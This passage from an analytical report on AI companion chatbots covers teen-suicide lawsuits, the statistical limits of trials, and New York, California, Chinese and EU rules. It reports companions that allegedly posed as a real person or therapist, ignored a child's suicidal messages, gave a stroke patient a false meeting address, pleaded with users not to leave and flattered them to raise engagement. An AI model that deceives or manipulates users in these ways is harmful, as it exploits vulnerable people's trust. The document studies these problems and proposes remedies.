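None of these studies provides much evidence about the worst outcomes. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become dependent on the app's characters, that they had drawn him into sexual conversations, and that some had presented themselves as a real person or a licensed therapist. She also alleged that the company had released the product to children without adequate safeguards and had not alerted his family when he wrote about suicide.

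Other families also sued. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a thirteen-year-old in Colorado, alleged that she had repeatedly told a character about suicidal thoughts and that the app never directed her to help. Suits in Texas and New York concerned children who survived, and included claims of self-harm and sexual exploitation.

Character.AI asked the Florida court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing among other things that the Constitution protects its chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with the families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app had caused a death, and the settlements don't show whether it did, because companies settle both strong and weak claims.

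To show that Character.AI raises the risk of suicide, researchers would need to find more suicides among its users than they would expect among similar people who don't use it. A count of deaths alone isn't enough, because if the app's 12 million monthly users died by suicide at the general American rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, about 1,700 would die each year even without any influence from the app.

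Trials of average users can't rule out rare, severe harm. If 981 people completed a trial and none came to severe harm, the true rate could still, by a standard statistical rule, be as high as 3 in 981, or about one in 327. Among 12 million users, that would be nearly 37,000 people. If a companion doubled a risk from 10 to 20 in 100,000 a year, a year-long trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The experiments described here also recruited adults, while the lawsuits concern children. For the same reasons, a trial could not confirm that companions sometimes prevent a suicide, as thirty of the Replika students believed.

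The transcripts in a lawsuit can show how the product behaved towards one child, which statistics can't. An operator whose characters ignore a thirteen-year-old's talk of suicide has failed her, whether or not a better answer would have saved her life. We can judge that without knowing the average effect of companions on teenagers. But we can't infer from a terrible transcript whether most users are better or worse off.

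### Studies that would settle it

The trial proposed earlier to measure trust could also answer much of the question of whether ordinary users end up better or worse off, if it ran for a year. Researchers would ask participants every month how lonely they felt, both at that moment and in general, and how much time they spent with other people. If in-person contact fell further in the companion group than in the group with no chatbot, the companion would be the cause, and researchers could distinguish between the three accounts of Dana's year. Asking users at a few random times what they would otherwise have been doing would show whether the companion was replacing friends or television.

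The group size suggested for the trust trial would be enough only to measure a companion's average effect, not to find out who gains and who loses. To detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between the effect on lonely people and the effect on everyone else, researchers would need about four times as many people, or 6,400 in each group. They should recruit lonely people deliberately, because a sample of the general public would contain too few of them.

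To study rare harms such as suicide attempts, researchers would have to start with people who have already experienced them. They could compare young people hospitalized after a suicide attempt with others of the same age, background and earlier mental health, and find out which chatbots, if any, each had used. Operators' records, shared with the consent of users or their families, would be better evidence than memory. Such a study can't remove every difference between the groups, but it needs hundreds of cases instead of hundreds of thousands of volunteers.

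Researchers could not ethically assign troubled teenagers to use a companion, but Character.AI created something close to an experiment when it barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in late 2025. Seventeen-year-olds lost access while eighteen-year-olds kept it. People a few months apart in age should otherwise be much alike, so a difference that emerged between them after the ban would probably be due to it. Some of the younger users will have lied about their age or moved to another app, which would make any effect look smaller. The comparison would also measure the effect of losing a companion, which may include grief, rather than the effect of never having had one. Within those limits, researchers could use the company's records and ordinary health data to find out within months whether the ban left seventeen-year-olds better or worse off.

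## Rules and designs meant to change the incentives

Lawmakers have not waited for such studies. Some of their measures make a harmful design cost the operator more than it earns. Others require that users be told about a risk but don't affect the operator's income. A small fine can also have little effect. If a practice earns $2 million a year and regulators have a one-in-four chance of catching it, the fine has to exceed $8 million to make the practice unprofitable.

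### Notices and suicide protocols

New York and California have each passed two laws on companions, the first for users in general and the second for minors.

| Law | In force from | Main protection | Maximum or minimum sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Notices and a suicide protocol | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Notices and a suicide protocol | Private suits for at least $1,000 per violation |
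| New York, S. 9051-B | January 2027 | Ban on twelve features for minors | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| California, SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Limits on minors' use, and risk assessments | Up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional |

Under the two earlier laws, an operator must have a procedure for responding to suicidal messages before it can run a companion, and that procedure must include referring the user to a crisis line. This requires the operator to build something rather than just post a warning, but it doesn't change how much the operator gains from a long conversation.

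Some rules only require operators to warn users that they are talking to an AI. New York operators must do this at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours during a long one, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice to adults only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. That test may exclude the people who need the notice most. *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, by US senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026), describes Mr Wongbandue, who found it hard to focus after a stroke. An AI companion repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and gave him a false address where they could meet.

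The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) counts a system as a companion only if it meets every part of the definition. An operator could therefore escape the law by removing the unprompted questions about feelings, and that change might benefit users. The definition also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so it may not cover ChatGPT. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* finds similar doubt about whether California's definition covers general-purpose chatbots.

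New York's maximum penalty of $15,000 a day comes to about $5.5 million a year, roughly what Character.AI took in during August 2026. The maximum doesn't rise with the number of users, so it matters least to the largest operators. Neither of the earlier laws appears to have produced a public penalty, and the biggest cases rest on older statutes. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 accuse it of breaking consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

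### Whether reminders help

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told WSKG (2025) that people know a companion is an AI but start treating it as human anyway, and that interrupting them with the reminders might stop feelings from developing. This theory about aliefs, or automatic responses, is plausible, but the evidence from related questions is discouraging. Warnings about flattery and labels on sponsored books changed what people noticed more than what they did.

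A reminder that a chatbot isn't human could even lead users to confide more. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people talked to an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves than those who believed a person did. Another reminder might reassure Dana that nobody is judging her, although Milo's operator still keeps what she writes.

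Reminders may also take away some of the comfort. Yidan Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that a message made people feel less heard when they learned that an AI had written it. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that reminders could distress isolated users by pointing out that the companion they love can never join them. This is an argument, not a trial result, and it is strongest for people who are already struggling.

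Most users will seldom see the three-hour reminder. Character.AI reported that its average user spent two hours a day on the service, which would not trigger it. An operator could find out what reminders do by randomly varying their timing and wording and following users for a few months. One version worth testing would tell Dana that the company stores this conversation and may change Milo without notice. Unlike the usual reminder, it would tell her something she might not know.

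### Limits on minors' use

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and afterwards they could still make stories and videos with its characters. Several families had already sued the company, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. Minors had become a legal liability and were not a large part of the business, with about a tenth of the American accounts in the later bankruptcy sale.

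California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because he thought it could amount to banning young people from the technology. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, in September 2026. The law sets defaults for children that only a parent can change: a companion may not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications, and use must stop after an hour in one session or two hours in a day (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Operators must also take reasonable steps to keep the companion from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

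These rules change the incentive by limiting the hours a child talks and the money she spends on extras, both of which are in the profit formula given earlier. Some evidence also supports the rule on memory, since Akbulut and colleagues found that people's disclosures rose fastest with a chatbot that remembered. The penalties grow with the number of children affected, so a negligent violation that reached 10,000 children could cost $50 million. But the two-hour limit covers only one operator's chatbots, so a child who reaches it can open another operator's app.

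The legislature made the rule on flattery less ambitious. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that defined sycophancy as validating users mainly to increase engagement. The final law refers instead to praise that is "disproportionate to the context", which is easier to judge from a transcript but no longer takes into account why the chatbot flatters. The law also seems to leave a gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's special rules for them without delaying the deletion, so those rules would ordinarily lapse in January 2027, six months before most of the replacements begin.

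New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), is broader and covers almost any chatbot that holds an adaptive conversation. For minors, it bans flattery, claims of human emotion, personal opinions and any suggestion of a personal relationship. Its most drastic remedy lets a court order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. An operator could therefore lose a model that it would have kept after a modest fine.

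Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear where ordinary responsiveness becomes illegal. The rule on memory, for example, bars a companion from using anything about a minor's health or personal life that it learned in an earlier session. Read literally, the rule would stop the companion from treating a fifteen-year-old more carefully today because she wrote about suicide last week. California's law exempts information needed for a child's safety.

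### Age checks

A rule for minors also affects adults, because the operator has to know which users are minors. In New York, an operator may offer the banned features only to users whose age it has checked. Dana would have to pass an age check before Milo could tell her it missed her. The operator must offer at least one method that either requires no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must also delete the information right after the check unless another law requires keeping it.

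Those safeguards matter because identity documents can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor held to handle disputes about age. A similar leak from a companion app could connect people's names to what they had confided. California relies mainly on an age bracket that the user's phone or app store sends to the app, so the operator does not need to see a document. This method collects less data, but it is only as reliable as the age entered when someone set up the phone. An operator can also skip the checks by giving every user the children's protections, but many adults would not want the resulting product.

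### China's rules on dependence

China's regulators have treated dependence as a risk in itself, for adults as well as children. In a December 2025 draft, they told providers not to make addiction or the replacement of human company a design goal. The draft would also have required providers to remind users to pause after two hours and to let them leave easily. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the rules' effect would depend on whether they covered only companions or virtually all chatbots.

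Five Chinese government agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launching a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Because a provider has to pay for the first assessment before the service earns any money, it has a reason to address users' dependence while it is still designing the product.

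A company can also avoid the cost by closing the product, as Alibaba did with Qwen's companion feature. This is easy for a large company that earns most of its money elsewhere, and its users bear most of the loss. The closures show that a strong incentive to avoid harm can also lead companies to leave the market, though they don't prove that the rules were wrong. Chinese regulators could have softened the effect by requiring long notice before any closure.

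### Data and advertising

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in April 2025. The authority found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data when the authority stepped in two years earlier. Luka's privacy notice was inadequate, and the company had no way of checking users' ages, although it said it excluded minors. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

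The fine was a quarter of the €20 million that European law allows even for a company with small revenues. It gives operators a reason to correct their legal basis, notices and age checks, but those that do can still make money from users' attachment. An adverse finding in the inquiry into training could affect the business more, because operators use conversations to improve their models.

SB 1119 addresses advertising more directly by barring operators from selling children's personal information or using what a child reveals about herself in conversation to target advertisements at her. They may still show her advertisements based on her age, rough location, device and any interest in goods that she expresses during the session. A fourteen-year-old who writes that she hates her skin should therefore see no advertisement chosen for that reason. If she then asks which cream to buy, she might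 see one based on that request, and the companion could lead her to make it with a single question.

The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people on sensitive data such as health or sexual orientation. But loneliness is not on that list, and a private chatbot may not count as an online platform. The United States has no comparable rule for adults. A stronger rule would forbid operators from targeting advertisements based on what a user writes to a companion, whether the advertisements appear in the chat or elsewhere. This would change the incentive, because an operator would earn no more from knowing that a user can't face the weekend alone. It would also reduce the income that pays for free versions, which might hurt lonely people with little money the most.

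Safety rules can work against privacy by requiring companies to keep sensitive data. SB 1119 requires an operator to keep records of a child's conversations about serious self-harm for at least three years in certain cases, such as after warning a parent of an imminent danger. Those records might help a family find out what happened, but they also contain the conversations a child would least want stolen or sold.

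### Evidence from inside the companies

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, to answer questions about their AI chatbots. The FTC approved the orders by three votes to none. It asked about revenue, child safety, and how the companies develop and approve characters, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC issues orders to companies providing AI chatbots*. The companies had 45 days to reply, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*.

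The FTC appears to have published no findings since. That isn't surprising, because a similar inquiry into social media began in December 2020 and didn't produce a report until September 2024. An inquiry doesn't itself penalise anyone, but it might make companies more careful about what they write down or what they do. The chatbots will have changed several times by the time the public sees the companies' answers.

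State reporting will start sooner, in July 2027, when SB 243 begins requiring operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The number will be hard to interpret, since a high count could mean many distressed users or an oversensitive filter. SB 1119 requires independent audits of child safety, the first by 2029 for existing products, but the public will see only high-level summaries. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which would include Character.AI, are exempt until 2032. The final law also dropped a provision from an earlier draft that would have let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data.

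### Proposals in Washington, London and Brussels

The GUARD Act, introduced the day before Character.AI's announcement, would ban AI companions for minors nationwide. As introduced, it would also require a chatbot to remind every user at least every 30 minutes that it is not human. Levy reports that Congress has so far left most AI regulation to the states. Any bill that does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

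Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, but it may not cover one that only talks to its user in private. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This change would do little about dependence, because messages pleading with a user to stay aren't illegal content.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit certain vulnerabilities, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A regulator could try to apply the ban to a companion that exploits loneliness, but the harm would be hard to prove because evidence on long-term well-being is weak. Since August 2026, the act has also required chatbots to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious. In November 2025, the European Parliament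 called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with a parent's consent, in a non-binding resolution. The European Commission has announced plans for a Digital Fairness Act against manipulative design, which could set clearer rules without requiring proof of serious harm in each case.

### A duty of loyalty

All these rules cover only particular acts, so an operator can look for a profitable act they don't cover. The law deals with this problem among doctors and lawyers by making them fiduciaries, people who must put a client's interests before their own in the matters entrusted to them. In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating some online companies as "information fiduciaries". They would owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, because users have to trust them with information and can't see how the companies use it.

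Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Their duty would forbid a company from designing tools or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust it. They also want specific rules under it, for example on how companies personalise services and influence users. Under such a duty, Milo's operator could charge Dana a subscription but couldn't use her messages to find the evenings when she is miserable enough to buy a call. A legislature could also extend the duty to anyone who buys her conversations.

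Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the best-known objection in 2019, before Khan became chair of the FTC. The directors of most large American companies already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If a company makes its money by holding users' attention and learning about them, its directors can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. Khan and Pozen expected courts to resolve the conflict by weakening the duty to users, so the company would gain a flattering title without changing its business.

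Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law. A company may not poison a river even if its shareholders would gain, and a statute could likewise prohibit disloyalty to users. This answers the claim that duties to shareholders and users are legally incompatible, but not Khan and Pozen's worry about enforcement, since disloyalty in a conversation is harder to measure than poison in a river. A vague duty would probably achieve little against AI companions, but one backed by rules on sales, data and product tests could change what operators earn from users who are struggling.

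Judges would also need to know what a user's best interests are. Dana may want Milo to agree with her tonight but be better off next year if it doesn't. A court need not settle every such case, just as courts don't decide which treatment every doctor should choose. It could ask whether the operator put its own income first, and records of rejected product versions would help show whether it did. California nearly adopted a more modest general duty in 2026. An earlier version of SB 1119, preserved by CalMatters (2026), required operators to ensure that companions posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

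### Cooler defaults and plain goodbyes

An operator could start every user with a companion that is friendly but doesn't claim feelings or say it missed them. Kirk and colleagues showed that a developer can reduce a chatbot's warmth without making it seem less helpful, and that people then feel less attached to it. Users would lose some comfort, since De Freitas and colleagues found in their experiments that a formal assistant relieved loneliness much less than a warm companion did.

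A company that makes its companion less warm may lose users to competitors that don't, because people found warmer versions more engaging. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage, but regulators would need a measure of warmth that they could apply to very different products.

The way companion apps respond to goodbyes is relatively easy to regulate. In an audit of six apps, Flourish never pressured users to stay, so it is possible to design an app this way. Outsiders can also check for such pressure. If a companion answered just 1% of goodbyes with an emotional appeal, an auditor who said goodbye 200 times would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one. Where longer sessions bring in advertising income, the penalty for these appeals would have to outweigh that income.

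The most ambitious change is to train companions on how users fare over months, as the theory of socioaffective alignment suggests. This is difficult because a good outcome arrives late and it is hard to tell what caused it. If Dana exchanges 3,000 messages with Milo in six months and then reports being glad of the time, the developer has to judge all of Milo's replies by that one answer, which Milo may have influenced.

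Long-term outcomes are more useful for choosing between two versions of a companion than for scoring single replies. With about 6,300 users assigned at random to each version, an operator would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in well-being of 0.05 standard deviations. Chai tested its engagement method on groups of 10,000 new users, so large operators have enough people. They would have to wait months instead of a week before choosing a version, and follow users who quit as well as those who stay. A rule could require such a test before any major release, but it would delay corrections to unsafe models unless it exempted those corrections.

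### Making it easier to leave

Letting users export their companions to other apps would weaken the hold that attachment gives an operator. If Dana could download her conversations, Milo's memories and the written description of its character in a format other apps accept, her operator would have to treat her better to keep her. European law already gives people a right to receive much of the data they have provided, but this right does not necessarily cover the operator's own instructions or its notes about them.

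An export would not preserve everything, because Milo also depends on the model's weights, which operators seldom release. Chinese users who moved their chats to other apps did not always find the same companion there. Publishing the weights when a service closes would help more, but anyone could then run a flawed model without safeguards. The exported file would also contain stories about Dana's sister, and an abusive partner could find it on Dana's laptop.

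Giving users notice before closing a service costs a healthy company little. Three months, which ByteDance allowed, leaves users time to export their data, say goodbye and arrange other help. A bankrupt company may not be able to pay for servers that long, so a rule requiring notice would work better if operators had to set aside the money in advance. Storing conversations only on the user's device would also help, because a failed company would have no archive to sell. The software would then have to detect whether a user is in crisis on the device itself.

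### Free speech and adults who want a warm companion

American courts could strike down some of these rules. The Supreme Court has generally tolerated laws that require businesses to state plain facts, so a required notice that a companion is an AI is fairly safe. A ban on flattery or personal opinions is more likely to be struck down because it restricts a chatbot's messages based on their content. In 2011 the court overturned a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that the games were protected speech. But in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites, so protecting children can justify some burden on adults.

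Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, as Judge Conway's ruling in the Garcia case showed. Even if it does, rules about billing, the sale of data, notice of changes and push notifications are easier to defend in court than rules about what a chatbot says. Lawmakers could also draw on Balkin's argument that the law may regulate speech within a relationship of trust, as it does when it holds a doctor liable for harmful advice. That argument would apply better to a companion that invites users to confide in it than to a novel or a video game.

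Lonely adults could still object to the rules even if every court upheld them. Rob and Vera, who turned to companions because they had too little human company, might find an assistant with little warmth or memory useless. Their objection is strongest against bans and weakest against limits on advertising or the sale of chats, which would take away nothing they want. An operator could keep the cooler default and let adults turn up the warmth, with a plain account of what is known about the effects. It would also have to let them turn the warmth back down without messages from Milo pleading with them not to.
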